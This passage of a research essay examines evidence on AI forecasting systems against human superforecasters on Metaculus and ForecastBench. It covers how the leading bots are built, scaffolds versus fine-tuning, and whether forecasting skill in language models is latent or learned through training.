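| Q1 2025 | −17.7 | −28.3 to −7.0 |
| Q2 2025 | −20.0 | −28.6 to −11.4 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.3 | −4.9 to 2.4 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.3 | about −6.6 to 6.1 |

Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, reports that the professionals led the ten best bots by 0.26 points per question in the summer. That is roughly the difference between giving the right answer a probability of 60.2% and 60%. The lead is far from significant (p = 0.935), but either team could really be several points better, because the p-value implies a standard error of about 3.2 points. The summer interval in the table comes from that standard error.

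Individual professionals still do better than individual bots. In the summer, four professionals beat every bot, and professionals took six of the top ten places, down from nine in the spring. Part of the bot team's strength comes from averaging. In the spring, the best single bot scored −4.51 against the professional team, while teams of two to ten bots scored around −2. Adding weaker bots undoes the benefit. All 274 summer bots combined scored −12.08, meaning they gave the actual outcome about 11% less probability than the professionals did.

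In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute concluded that AI systems had likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench, based on tests of whether each system's accuracy differed from the superforecasters'. The one-sided p-value was 0.41 for the leading system, from Cassi AI, about 0.15 for two xAI entries and 0.14 for one from Google DeepMind. The last three values are weaker evidence of parity, because a system moderately less accurate than the superforecasters could easily produce them. Cassi AI's system was also the first named system to rank above the superforecasters' median on market questions.

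The standings had changed little by autumn. Harford (2026), in *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?*, gives index scores, shown here with approximate Brier scores in parentheses, of 68.9 for superforecasters (0.097), 68.8 for the best specialized systems (0.097), 62.8 for ordinary people (0.138) and just over 61 for general models without special tuning (0.152).

Good Judgment, a company that supplies superforecasters' forecasts to clients, disputes the comparison. Its *Not So Fast* objects that the human scores come from a single exercise in July 2024, in which the superforecasters worked largely alone and rarely updated their forecasts. Research on the IARPA tournament found that teams do better than individuals, so the exercise probably understates what superforecasters can do. The company's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* adds that hundreds of AI entries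 compete against one human baseline, so the best entry may owe some of its score to luck.

The institute concedes much of this. It cautions that the comparison relies on a statistical extrapolation that becomes less reliable over time, and that the overlapping confidence intervals suggest parity rather than an AI lead.

Metaculus's contest avoids most of these problems, and its result is similar. Its professionals have three days per question and can discuss it with each other, and Metaculus picks the bot team using separate questions. Good Judgment cites this contest as support, quoting a statement that the professionals had won every season "by a large margin". That was broadly true up to mid-2025, but the two 2026 seasons don't support it.

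Good Judgment also points to a *Financial Times* backtest on US interest-rate decisions, in which an AI system did no better than the market, partly because it relied on market prices. Before the September 2025 decision, superforecasters put the probability of a rate cut at 100%, while the market was in the low 90s. They were right, but this is weak evidence of better judgment. A market price of 92% would have had a Brier score of 0.0064, so moving to 100% improved the score very little and would have worsened it much more if the cut had not come.

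New human forecasts would do more to settle the question than further argument. The institute planned a new superforecaster round for autumn 2026, and in October Harford said the forecasts were still being gathered. On 19 November, Alexander (2026) still cited the July comparison in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* as evidence that AI systems equal or beat top humans.

Alexander's other evidence is the Metaculus Cup, an open tournament for humans and bots. On 20 August 2026, bots held five of the top ten places in the summer Cup. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) reports that a bot called laertes was first, Cassi fourth and Mantic fifth. De Neufville works with the forecasting company Preseen, but describes such placings as more like exhibition results than stringent tests.

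A high rank in the Cup can also overstate a bot's skill, because many entrants answer few questions. In the spring Cup, one of Metaculus's simple bots came 33rd out of 1,130 entrants, but it was also 33rd among the 54 who had answered more than 75% of the questions.

### How the leaders are built

Companies disclose little about their systems, and a description that leaves out training doesn't establish that there was none.

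| System | Live result | Disclosed design | Trained for forecasting? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cassi | Top AI system on ForecastBench, July 2026; 6th in Metaculus's spring bot tournament | Sub-questions, filtered search results and several models, with another model writing the final forecast | Not mentioned |
| GreeneiBot2 | 1st in the spring bot tournament | Several search services at once, screenshots of the pages that settle questions, repeated forecasts | Not mentioned |
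| Preseen | 2nd and 5th in the spring bot tournament | An agent that reads original documents | Unknown |
| Mantic | 4th in the spring bot tournament | Research agents and scenario tools | Yes in a published experiment; unknown for live entries |
| FutureSearch | Average score worthy of the top five in spring, but on only 51 questions | A forecasting scaffold | Unknown |
| Torchcast | Top three places on ForecastBench's preliminary board, July 2026 | Several agents using Torchcast's own models and commercial ones | Yes, but the models' role is unknown |
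| Lightning Rod's Foresight-32B | 1st on Prophet Arena's sports questions | A 32-billion-parameter model trained on resolved questions | Yes |
| xAI and Google DeepMind entries | Statistically level with superforecasters on ForecastBench, July 2026 | Not described by the institute | Unknown |

Cassi's design closely resembles Halawi and colleagues' scaffold from 2024, but that earlier system clearly trailed the human crowd. Newer models and better search probably account for much of the progress since then, though the two systems can't be compared directly because they faced different questions.

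For one question in the Metaculus Cup, Preseen's agent read election results in Amharic documents from Ethiopia's electoral board. For another, it monitored Vatican newsletters for the Pope's travel plans. De Neufville thinks this capacity for research is AI's main advantage over humans, since an agent can do in half an hour what would take a person a week.

Metaculus's surveys of bot makers provide better evidence about the base models behind its leading bots. In the spring 2026 survey, the ten highest-placed respondents all used GPT-5.2 or a newer OpenAI model for at least part of their final forecast, and nine used GPT-5.4. Some may have combined these with fine-tuned models of their own. In the survey from the fourth quarter of 2024, only one of thirteen bot makers with above-average scores had done any fine-tuning.

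The live evidence for trained models is narrower. Torchcast led only the preliminary board, which ranks systems on dataset questions, and its commercial models may account for most of its performance. Foresight-32B's first place was in a single subject. It scored 0.179 in a backtest on Metaculus questions, compared with 0.211 for Qwen3-235B, a general model about seven times its size. This is a substantial gain for a small model, but Qwen3-235B was not the strongest general model available.

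ForecastBench's scores don't show how much scaffolding or fine-tuning contributes to the specialized systems' performance. The best of these systems beat ordinary models by about 0.055 in Brier score. If Harford's figure for ordinary models comes from the baseline board, those models were not given market prices, while the specialized systems had access to them. Dominus's figures imply that seeing the price improves a simple model's score by about 0.13 on market questions, or 0.065 on a test where half the questions are market questions. Access to the price could therefore explain the whole lead.

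Trading profits are no more informative. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* relays a founder's account of an AI system that turned $35 into $2 million on the prediction market Kalshi in seven months. Founders whose systems lost money have less reason to talk about it, and a profit doesn't show whether it came from scaffolding or training.

### Is a good scaffold worth nine months of progress?

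*AI forecasting in 2026* (2026), a synthesis of 11 Metaculus analyses, estimates the value of a scaffold in months of progress by general models. In the autumn 2025 bot tournament, the top five bots beat a simple Metaculus bot running GPT-5 by 5 to 11 peer-score points per question. General models were improving by about 0.9 points a month, so that lead equals 5.6 to 12.2 months of progress, with a midpoint of about nine.

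The synthesis calls the simple bot "non-scaffolded", but like all of Metaculus's standard bots it has a simple scaffold. The estimate therefore compares a good scaffold with a simple one. The gain from a good scaffold would be considerably larger if the baseline were a model with no access to news.

Other features of the comparison make the advantage look too large. The top five were the best of 134 bots, so some of them were probably lucky. In the following season, the leading bots' 95% intervals were about 8.5 points wide, so a moderately lucky season could add two points to a bot's average. Bot makers could also improve their systems during that season, while Metaculus left its own unchanged.

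Some of the advantage may come from extra computation rather than clever design. When Metaculus ran eight models at both standard and high reasoning effort in spring 2026, all eight scored higher at high effort. GPT-5.1's score rose from 4.6 to 11.3 in a ranking of Metaculus's own bots. That gain came from changing one setting, and it is within the range credited to a good scaffold.

The rate of 0.9 points a month is also uncertain. Metaculus' *Measuring the forecasting accuracy of AI* ranks general models on a scale that sets GPT-4o at zero. Claude Opus 4.5, which came out 18 months after GPT-4o, scores 19.5, so progress between them averaged about 1.1 points a month. From OpenAI's o3 (14.5 at high effort) to Opus 4.5 seven months later, it averaged only about 0.7. At these rates, 5 to 11 points would correspond to between 5 and 15 months of progress.

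Newer models don't always score higher. At high effort, GPT-5 scored slightly lower than o3, which is four months older, and GPT-5.2 scored lower than GPT-5.1. A developer who waits nine months for better models may not gain as much as a good scaffold would provide.

Alexander gave a newer figure in November 2026, writing that general models were about six months behind the specialized systems, but he showed no calculation. Metaculus's projections imply a longer lag. In May 2026, Metaculus extrapolated that its single-prompt bots would pass the professionals around June 2027, more than a year after the team of scaffolded bots had nearly caught up. But that team also benefited from averaging ten different systems, so scaffolding alone can't explain the difference.

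Six months to a year is a reasonable estimate of what the scaffolds of late 2025 were worth, but it may not apply to other models. Metaculus' *FutureEval* adds that a scaffold is worth this much "only on top of the right model". This fits earlier results, in which simple bots using the newest models often finished in the top five when many competitors were running older ones. After most bot makers switched to leading models in autumn 2025, differences between scaffolds became easier to see.

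### What did the winning bot makers do differently?

Metaculus surveyed the bot makers after that autumn tournament. *FutureEval Forecasting Bot-Maker Survey* (grace_mclain, 2026) reports 39 responses, 29 of them from prizewinners. Winners' bots made a median of about 28 language-model calls per question, compared with 7 for the other bots. The 15 best-placed winners spent about $1.40 per question, and the lower half spent $0.50. About a third of winners had their bots look up similar questions that had already resolved, but none of the ten non-winners did.

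These differences don't show that the habits caused the better scores. Teams with more money can afford more calls, but also better models and more testing. There were only ten non-winners, so two or three different answers would have noticeably changed some comparisons.

Another problem is that respondents were not typical of bot makers in general, because Metaculus required prizewinners to complete the survey to get their money but made it optional for everyone else. When Metaculus repeated the survey in spring 2026, 62% of the respondents it analysed had won a prize, compared with 28% of all participants.

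Some of the analysis looked only at winners, which can also distort correlations. A winning bot that lacks one useful feature usually has some other strength that made up for it. A feature that helps bots in general may therefore seem useless among winners, and the reverse can happen too.

The spring survey is a useful check on the autumn results:

| Habit | Correlation with score, autumn 2025 | Spring 2026 |
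|---|---|---|
| Capping extreme forecasts | +0.48 (winners only) | −0.03 |
| Number of research sources | +0.42 | +0.19 |
| Calculating base rates explicitly | +0.38 (winners only) | +0.02 |
| Hours spent on development | +0.08 | +0.32 |

Two of the strongest correlations from autumn disappeared in the spring survey, and hours of work, which had seemed irrelevant, moved up. None of the 33 features in the spring survey had a statistically significant correlation after correction for the number of tests. The highest correlation, 0.42, was for using GPT-5.4 to make the final forecast. Moving forecasts away from 50% had a correlation of −0.30, although this kind of recalibration had helped in several backtests. *AI forecasting in 2026* had rated capping and base-rate calculation as moderately well supported, but the spring results weaken the case for both.

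The surveys provide even less evidence about training. *What AI Forecasting Strategy Works Best?* lists correlations for spring 2026, but none for fine-tuning. Such a correlation would be hard to interpret because, according to the paper's caveats, teams that can afford to fine-tune a model can also afford more computation for each forecast.

### A fine-tuned bot against plain ones

One bot maker entered a fine-tuned version of OpenAI's o4-mini in a four-week Metaculus tournament in autumn 2025, alongside versions that had not been fine-tuned. Training used 979 examples from 344 questions, cost $1,670 and took about 35 hours of engineering work. The reward was based 60% on forecast accuracy and 40% on a grade for reasoning.

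The trained model ran in a complex scaffold. Three pairs of agents, each with a researcher and a forecaster, worked in parallel. An aggregator looked for a middle ground between them and stopped once their forecasts had stayed within two percentage points for two rounds. The plain bots used Metaculus's standard scaffold. On the 35 questions that all three bots answered, their average baseline scores were:

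| Bot | All 35 questions | 26 yes/no questions | 9 numerical questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned o4-mini, complex scaffold | 3.23 | −0.70 | 14.59 |
| Plain o4-mini | 4.16 | 2.40 | 9.25 |
| Plain o4-mini, high reasoning effort | 1.82 | not reported | not reported |

The fine-tuned bot lost to the ordinary plain bot by 0.93 points per question, or about 33 points in total. One question could have reversed the result, since the bot gained 77 points by forecasting that the clothing company Inditex would stay in favour with Metaculus forecasters and lost 62 on a question about US tax credits. The plain bot also did worse with more reasoning effort, which is another sign of noise, because o4-mini and the other seven models all did better with high effort in Metaculus's much larger comparison the following spring.

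Even a clear result would have been hard to interpret, because the bots differed in both training and scaffold, and one difference might have helped while the other hurt. OpenAI's data rules had also forced the developer to compress the web research in the training examples, so the model learned to use research findings but not to search for them.

The bot's two memorable questions do suggest a weakness in predicting how other forecasters will behave. Both were about whether the Metaculus community's forecast would stay above or rise above some level by a certain date. On the tax-credit question, the bot found several law firms' analyses confirming that a new rule existed, and gave a 74% chance that forecasters would notice within the next few weeks, but they did not. The bot had researched the law well but misjudged how quickly people would react. A bot without fine-tuning could make similar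 mistakes, so this example can't be attributed to the fine-tuning.

### How long does a fine-tuned model stay competitive?

A model's weights don't change after training, so its knowledge becomes outdated while competitors adopt newer models. Metaculus entered the same GPT-4o bot in three successive tournaments. Wilson and Bash report that it placed 4th in the third quarter of 2024, 17th in the next quarter, and 44th, second to last, in early 2025. GPT-4o was not fine-tuned for forecasting, but a fine-tuned model that nobody updates faces the same problem.

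Fine-tuned forecasters usually start with another disadvantage, because developers mostly train open-weight models, which are weaker than the best closed ones. *AI forecasting in 2026* concludes that training could bring such models close to the previous generation of closed models. Mantic's fine-tuned gpt-oss-120b did better and matched Gemini 3 Pro, though in a backtest with possible leakage. Mantic recommended combining it with other models, but that combination had not been used live by May 2026.

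Turtel and colleagues used training to improve a small model's Brier score by about 0.016 in each of their experiments with around 10,000 questions. On ForecastBench, the best general models were improving by 0.016 a year across all questions, and by 0.036 a year on market questions when they had no scaffold. At those rates, general models would improve by as much as the trained model did in roughly five months to a year.

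The two cases use different questions, so this is only a guide to the order of magnitude. It also measures the trained model against its own starting point, not against the best general model, which may already be ahead when training finishes.

Scaffolds lose their advantage more slowly than fine-tuned models because their builders can usually swap in a newer model. They still need to test it, since GPT-5.2 did worse than GPT-5.1 with Metaculus's standard prompt. A team that fine-tunes has to repeat the training on each new model, and if the model is closed, it needs permission from the company that owns it. Repeating the work may take fairly little training, since the Thinking Machines recipe got most of its gain from a few hundred questions.

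Nobody has published a live test of one leading model with and without training, each in both a simple and a good scaffold. FutureSearch (2026) explains that tournaments are a poor way to test individual changes because results take months to arrive, and the news, the questions and the competing bots all change in the meantime. Entering all four versions in the same season would give them identical conditions, but it wouldn't make the results arrive sooner. A Metaculus season lasts about three months and its last questions resolve weeks later, so a newer model may be available before the results are in. The results would still help a team decide whether to train that newer model.

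## Is forecasting skill latent or trained in?

Training improved forecasts in most of these experiments, but a better score doesn't show whether the model learned a new skill or only began to use one it already had. Suppose a model is underconfident and gives a probability of 60% whenever the evidence justifies 85%. A better prompt might fix this, and if no prompt does, training on a few hundred resolved questions might. But a model that can't distinguish ministers who will survive a scandal from those who will resign may have to learn the difference from thousands of cases.

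These examples correspond to three claims about forecasting skill in general:

- The skill is ready. A general model forecasts well once it has the right prompt and tools.
- The skill is latent. The model has it but needs a little training to show it.
- The skill is new. Training creates it.

A developer who thinks the model already has forecasting skill should spend money on search and other parts of the scaffold, while one who thinks the skill must be trained in should spend it on training data.

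### What each claim predicts

| Test | Ready | Latent | New |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training questions needed | None | Hundreds, after which gains level off | Many thousands, with gains continuing |
| Many answers from the untrained model | Most are already good | Good judgment is present but inconsistent | Good judgment is missing |
| What training improves | Very little | Mainly calibration | Discrimination as well |
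| Gains on stronger models | Very small | Smaller than on weak models | Still large |
| Performance in new subjects | Good without training | Gains carry over | Gains mostly stay in the subject of the training |

A little training can fix calibration because one correction, such as making bolder forecasts, applies to every question. Discrimination usually takes more data because the model has to learn which details matter in each kind of case. But a model could also improve its discrimination by using information it had been ignoring, and a new skill, such as reading resolution criteria carefully, would help in every subject. So no single test can show whether forecasting skill was latent or trained in.

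### Quick gains and slow gains

The early gains from training seem to come from latent skill. In the Thinking Machines recipe, more than half of the improvement came from the first 256 questions. Afifi and colleagues used only 2,113 questions, and their largest and most reliable gains were in calibration and the share of forecasts the model completed. Calibration error fell by 30% to 40% with search, without search, and when the model could see the market price. Because this gain hardly depended on what the model could read, it was probably a correction to the model's general level of confidence.

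Accuracy on written answers improves more slowly. In *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future*, Llama-3.1-8B was still improving after about 52,000 questions, and had by then overtaken Qwen3-235B, a general model almost 30 times its size. The gain went beyond calibration, but the skill could still be partly latent if the model learned to choose better among answers it could already produce.

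### What improves, and does it carry over?

The clearest test of calibration against discrimination comes from biology. In *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?*, Igoe, Grand and colleagues (2026) asked models for the probability that an experiment would support a hypothesis, for example that a certain drug increases the activity of a certain gene in a type of cancer cell. The models first read the results of up to 16 related experiments. The team then trained Qwen3-30B on 32,000 such questions in each of three fields.

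Discrimination here means how often a model gives a higher probability to a true hypothesis than to a false one when each is picked at random. Random guessing would score 50%. Claude Opus 5 scored 75.2% and GPT-5.6 Sol 73.7%, but neither had a Brier score significantly better than 0.25, because their probabilities were mostly too low. The best of the trained versions scored 82.0%, with a Brier score of 0.177.

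The improvement in calibration is less impressive than it looks, because training revealed that half the hypotheses were true, a proportion Igoe and colleagues had set when choosing the questions. Telling the models to start from 50% helped modestly, and Platt scaling nearly matched the calibration of the trained versions. But learning this proportion can't explain the rise in discrimination from 75% to 82%.

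That rise looks like new skill, because it did not carry over to other fields. When the team trained a model on two fields and tested it on the third, the model kept between 26% and 70% of the fully trained version's performance on the Brier score, depending on the field. Its calibration (how well it set its confidence overall) carried over, but its discrimination (how well it told which results to trust) did not.

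Evidence from forecasting is less complete but mostly similar. OpenForecaster, the model from *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning*, also became better calibrated on factual and exam questions that were not about the future. Yet in the same study, training only on written-answer questions did not improve yes/no forecasts. *Forecasting Supply Chain Disruptions with Foresight Learning* (2026) trained a model in a single field. The model's calibration error fell from 0.174 to 0.053, and its discrimination improved.

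Some agents have also become better at distinguishing events that happen from those that don't. Before training, the Qwen3.6 agent tested by Chai and colleagues gave more than 80% confidence on 42% of its forecasts, and only 77% of those were right. After training, it gave more than 90% confidence about as often as before, but every forecast at that level was right. Greater caution can't explain this, but market prices found during research might. Ye and colleagues also reported higher accuracy after training, even though in their reader swaps most of the gain in Brier score came from judgment rather than search.

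### What general models can already do

Tournaments provide the strongest evidence that much of the skill is latent. Mantic's system beat the community forecast and most of the professionals in the autumn 2025 Metaculus Cup without fine-tuning, according to the company's guest post for Thinking Machines. Many other leading bots also use general models. A good scaffold around a general model is therefore enough for high-level forecasting, at least on short-term public questions.

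However, a general model's forecasting skill didn't necessarily come from pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. Developers later train these models extensively on mathematics, programming and other tasks, and may include forecasting questions without announcing it. The tournament results show that users don't have to train the model themselves, but they don't rule out forecasting training by its developer.

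Mantic's experiment with gpt-oss-120b is some evidence that training adds something, because the trained model's forecasts differed from those of equally accurate general models. If training only brought out a skill that all these models share, one might expect their forecasts to become more alike. But gpt-oss-120b may have differed from the others before training, and two models can disagree just because one is more confident. A better test would recalibrate all the models and compare their errors before and after training.

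There is little evidence on whether stronger models gain less from fine-tuning. With the Thinking Machines recipe, GLM-5.3 gained more than the smaller Qwen3.8-27B (0.052 compared with 0.029), the opposite of what we would expect if the skill were latent. However, formatting and possible leakage make the comparison unreliable. Igoe and colleagues' small model overtook two leading models at discrimination, so the leading models' general ability did not make up for their lack of specialized training. Nobody has published a large forecasting experiment that trains one of the strongest closed models.

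### Does reinforcement learning add abilities?

Researchers disagree more broadly about whether reinforcement learning gives models new abilities or makes existing ones more reliable. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* by giving models many attempts at each problem. Their measure, pass@*k*, counts a problem as solved if at least one of *k* attempts succeeds. If reinforcement learning only makes correct answers more frequent, the model without it should catch up as *k* increases.

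Given enough attempts, the untrained models overtook the trained ones. On one set of mathematics problems, the trained version of a 32-billion-parameter model did better with a single attempt, but the untrained version solved about 9% more problems when each had 128 attempts. To check that the untrained models weren't just guessing, the team read their solutions to 25 problems they rarely got right, and found sound reasoning in at least one attempt on 24 of them.

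*What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) examined 29 school mathematics problems that a small model got wrong before training and right afterwards. The untrained model solved all 29 when given 64 attempts at each. Longer training modestly improved reasoning, but better formatting accounted for much more of the total gain.

Other researchers have found abilities after training that the original model did not show. In *RL Grokking Recipe* (2025), a 4-billion-parameter model solved none of a family of puzzles in 128 attempts each, but solved them all after reinforcement learning in stages. The paper also cites an earlier project in which prolonged training helped a model solve letter puzzles it had previously done badly on.

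Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, found that ordinary reinforcement learning lowered the share of problems solved within 256 attempts by 0.5 percentage points, while their own method raised it by 9.8 points. In each of three rounds, they picked out problems at the edge of the model's ability and had it imitate a teacher's solutions to 20 of them before reinforcement learning. The new ability may therefore have come from the teacher. Yue and colleagues likewise found that imitating a stronger model can teach new reasoning.

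In *Primitives and Paths*, Qu (2026) argues that both sides can be right because the result depends on what the model can do before training. Qu taught three small models two operations on five-digit strings. One moves the first digit to the end, so 41273 becomes 12734. The other adds 3 to the first digit, so 12734 becomes 42734. The models performed each operation almost perfectly, but they never solved a test problem that combined the two, even with 64 attempts per problem.

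Reinforcement learning did not improve two of these models, but it raised the third's first-attempt accuracy from 0% to 48%. Qu then found that the third model had solved 6 of 2,000 practice problems before training, which gave the training something to reinforce. After learning from 100 worked combinations, Qwen3-1.7B, one of the other two, solved 6% of the test problems, and reinforcement learning then raised this to 45%. In these experiments, reinforcement learning helped only when the model could already solve some problems.

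Forecasting is different because every probability receives some reward. Even if all the sampled forecasts are bad, one is usually less bad than the others, and training can reinforce it. But if a question asks who will become prime minister and no sampled answer names the right person, a Brier reward can only train the model to be less confident. Training can therefore improve calibration on questions the model never gets right, but accuracy gains have to come from questions it sometimes gets right. This may be one reason calibration improves so quickly.

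### Why "many tries" tests need adapting

Pass@*k* doesn't work for yes/no forecasts, because someone who guesses at random will be right at least once in ten attempts 99.9% of the time. Asking for probabilities and keeping the best one doesn't help. If a program picks $k$ probabilities at random between 0 and 1, the best of them has an expected Brier score of

$$\frac{2}{(k+1)(k+2)}$$

With 64 attempts, this is about 0.0005, which would make a random-number generator an almost perfect forecaster.

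A fair version of the test has to combine the forecasts without using the outcome. For instance, researchers could average 64 forecasts from the untrained model and apply Platt scaling fitted on earlier questions, then do the same with the trained model and compare the scores. If the scores matched, the untrained model's answers would already contain the useful information. The rule for combining forecasts has to be simple, because a complicated one could learn to forecast by itself.

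Questions with written answers come closer to the original test, since a model is unlikely to name the right person by luck. In *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say*, Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues (2026) made a 32-billion-parameter forecasting model answer without reasoning first. On 67% of questions, it gave the same answer that it most often gave after reasoning, and reasoning raised accuracy by only 1.9 percentage points. When the answer given without reasoning was wrong, the right one was usually not among the model's candidates.

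More attempts would rarely help with such questions, but better information might. A smaller model from the same family was right on 86% to 94% of questions when the retrieved news mentioned the correct answer, and on about 30% when it didn't. This comparison probably exaggerates the effect of retrieval, because questions whose answers appear in the news are likely to be easier. The models had already been trained on forecasting, so the experiment shows what they still lacked but can't measure how much that training had helped.

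### Did chat training hide good calibration?

After pretraining, developers train models to follow instructions and hold conversations. In 2023 OpenAI reported that GPT-4 was very well calibrated on exam questions before this training and clearly worse afterwards. If the same happens with forecasts, some forecasting training may only restore calibration lost in chat training. But the result may not carry over, because OpenAI measured the probability the model internally assigned to each answer, and models usually write their forecasts as text.

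Newer evidence suggests that the effects of chat training vary. Cho and Koshiyama (2026), in *OptimismBench*, compared 11 models before and after it. They asked each model for the probability that something would succeed and, separately, that it would fail. If $s$ is the first percentage and $f$ the second, their measure is

$$s - (100 - f) = s + f - 100$$

A model that gives success a 60% probability and failure 50% scores +10. Cho and Koshiyama interpret a positive score as optimism, but a model that gave success 50% and failure 60% would also score +10. A positive score means that the two probabilities add up to more than 100%, which could be because the model overestimates the probability of whatever it is asked about.

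Chat training lowered this score for all five Qwen models and raised it for all four Llama models. Qwen3-14B went from +16.1 to −0.1, almost perfect consistency, while Llama-3.1-70B went from −3.1 to +12.2. Five of the 11 models ended closer to zero and six ended further away. Some Llama models often gave unusable answers before chat training, which makes their changes less certain. The study shows that chat training can shift a model's stated probabilities in either direction, but it doesn't measure calibration, because consistent probabilities can still be wrong.

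Other evidence suggests that models have information about their own accuracy that doesn't appear in their output. Sarfati and colleagues left the weights of two general models unchanged and trained small classifiers, called probes, to predict from each model's internal activity whether its answer would be right.

| Model | Calibration error, stated | Calibration error, probe | Discrimination, stated | Discrimination, probe |
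|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.7-Flash | 0.287 | 0.054 | 0.669 | 0.768 |
| GLM-4.5-Air | 0.255 | 0.102 | 0.691 | 0.783 |

Discrimination here is the chance that a right answer gets higher confidence than a wrong one. The gains in discrimination are better evidence of latent skill than the gains in calibration, since Platt scaling might have fixed much of the calibration error. In cases where the reasoning had not already revealed the answer or probability, the gain was still clear for GLM-4.5-Air but not for GLM-4.7-Flash.

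The probe results don't prove that the skill was entirely latent. The probes were trained on answers to 3,945 resolved questions, so they may have learned which kinds of question are hard. But in the 8-billion-parameter model trained on forecasting, the probe and the stated confidence had almost the same discrimination, about 0.76. This is consistent with the idea that forecasting training teaches a model to express information it already has, though the models differ in too many other ways to be sure.

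A separate calibrator can have a similar effect. *Aligning LLMs with Human Uncertainty* (2026) used a small language model to adjust the written forecasts of a larger one. The adjusted forecasts beat those of models fine-tuned for forecasting, and the calibrator improved the fine-tuned models' forecasts too. Because the calibrator also learned from human forecasts, it may have added some human judgment as well as correcting the model's confidence.

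### Does scientific reasoning carry over to scientific forecasting?

If forecasting skill came automatically with general ability, models that reason well about science should also be good at predicting scientific advances. In *Scientific reasoning does not reliably translate into scientific forecasting in frontier AI* (May 2026), Wu, Lu and colleagues tested this on 4,760 scientific events. For each event, a model might have to choose the method that would lead to an advance, or predict whether or when the advance would happen.

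GPT-5.4 chose the right method 79% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. But its yes/no forecasts were 49% accurate, and all six models scored between 45% and 53%. The models also predicted dates that were too late, by an average of 9.5 months for GPT-5.4. On a sample of 500 events, searching for information from before the cutoff improved the results but did not remove these weaknesses.

The yes/no result may partly reflect how the researchers made the questions. They took published findings and altered the details to create false versions. One question was whether researchers would show by December 2025 that a certain type of drug strengthened opioid painkillers in mice without worsening their side effects. GPT-5.4 answered No because such a specific finding was unlikely. That reasoning is usually sensible, but the question existed only because someone had made that finding. The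 model's accuracy was only about one percentage point higher on events before its training cutoff, which suggests that the questions depended on details that were hard to know or remember.

The late dates have a similar problem. Every event in the collection had happened by March 2026, so advances that took longer were missing. A forecaster who correctly allowed for long delays would therefore seem to predict dates that were too late.

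The study is still evidence that scientific knowledge and a search tool aren't enough for scientific forecasting. It doesn't show whether the missing skill is latent or has to be trained in, because Wu and colleagues didn't train the models. Igoe and colleagues' results suggest that training can help, but predicting an experiment's result from 16 related experiments is a much narrower task than predicting the course of a field.

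### What human forecasters learned in an hour

The Good Judgment Project, the team that won the IARPA tournament, ran a comparable test on people. Mellers and colleagues randomly assigned volunteers to receive training or not, and to work alone or in teams. The training took less than an hour and taught people to use base rates, average several estimates and watch for common biases. It improved calibration and discrimination, and the project's researchers later reported that it improved Brier scores by 6% to 11% in each of four years. Turtel and colleagues' model improved by about 7% after training on 10,000 questions.

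An hour is too short to learn much about world politics, so the training probably helped people use what they already knew, which resembles latent skill. The training was also more like a prompt than fine-tuning, since it consisted of general advice rather than thousands of outcomes. Yet similar advice in prompts hardly helped the language models that Schoenegger and colleagues tested. The models may already have absorbed the advice from books and articles about forecasting, or may have been unable to apply it.

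Teams also did better than people working alone, since members could share information and question one another's reasoning. The superforecasters did better still, partly because of selection, but also because they worked in teams and put in more effort. For machines, the nearest equivalent of selection is choosing a better general model, which can improve a system's forecasts without further training.

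### An experiment to separate the three claims

On the existing evidence, calibration looks mostly latent, while discrimination in a specialized field can be trained in. For world events in general, experiments have not separated better discrimination from the effects of leakage, market prices and newer knowledge well enough to tell whether it is latent or trained in.

A decisive experiment would use three models of different strength from the same family, including one of the strongest available. Researchers would test several versions of each:

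| Version | What it would measure |
|---|---|
| Untrained model in the best available scaffold | Ready skill |
| The same, averaging 64 forecasts and applying Platt scaling | Information already in the untrained model's answers |
| Trained with random rewards | Effects of the training process and of reading the training articles |
| Trained on 250, 1,000, 4,000, 16,000 and 64,000 real outcomes | How quickly skill appears and whether it levels off |

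Every version would read the same articles, without access to market prices. The trained versions would also average 64 forecasts and use Platt scaling, so that any remaining advantage mostly reflects discrimination. Training would cover subjects such as politics and economics, and the test would add others, such as science and sport. The test questions would be live, and some would require written answers so that researchers could check whether the untrained model ever produced the right one.

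Qu recommends measuring a model's abilities before training and deciding in advance how to interpret the results. Another of Qu's methods is to give the model part of a solution and see whether it can finish. In forecasting, researchers could supply an expert's base rate or a correct reading of the resolution criteria. If the base rate greatly improved the forecast, the model's main weakness would be finding the right comparison rather than adjusting for the details of the case.

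One test is to fine-tune a model on different numbers of forecasting questions and compare the trained versions with the untrained model in its scaffold. If the untrained model matched them, the skill would be ready to use without training. The skill would be latent if training on 250 to 1,000 questions produced most of the gain, including in subjects outside the training. Two results would be evidence of new skill. The model would keep getting better at distinguishing events that happen from those that don't as training grew to 64,000 questions, mostly in the trained subjects, and it would give right answers that the untrained model never gave in 64 attempts. Detecting a difference of 0.005 in Brier score could take thousands of questions per subject.

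## Does the measured skill extend to strategic questions?

Most of the questions behind these results are about whether a publicly reported event will happen within the next few weeks or months. A company considering entering a foreign market would instead want to know whether it will succeed, how its largest rival will respond, what the market will look like in five years, and what could go wrong that nobody on the board has thought of. Forecasting platforms rarely ask such questions because the answers may depend on a choice nobody has made yet, arrive years too late, or have no agreed scoring rule.

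Developers tune both scaffolds and trained models on public questions that resolve soon. Murphy tested a scaffold on ForecastBench questions, of which the dataset questions resolved within 90 days, and *FutureWorld* trained its models on questions that resolved the next day. Good scores on such questions are only indirect evidence of skill on strategic questions.

### A conditional forecast is not the effect of an action

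Suppose conditions in the foreign market are equally likely to be good or bad, and the company's managers can partly tell which. They enter 90% of the time when conditions are good and 20% of the time when they are bad. Entry succeeds 80% of the time in good conditions and 30% of the time in bad ones. In 200 cases, half of them good, the company would enter 110 times and succeed 78 times, so the correct forecast of success given entry is 71%. But if the board made the company enter regardless of conditions, it would succeed in 110 of the 200 cases, or 55%.

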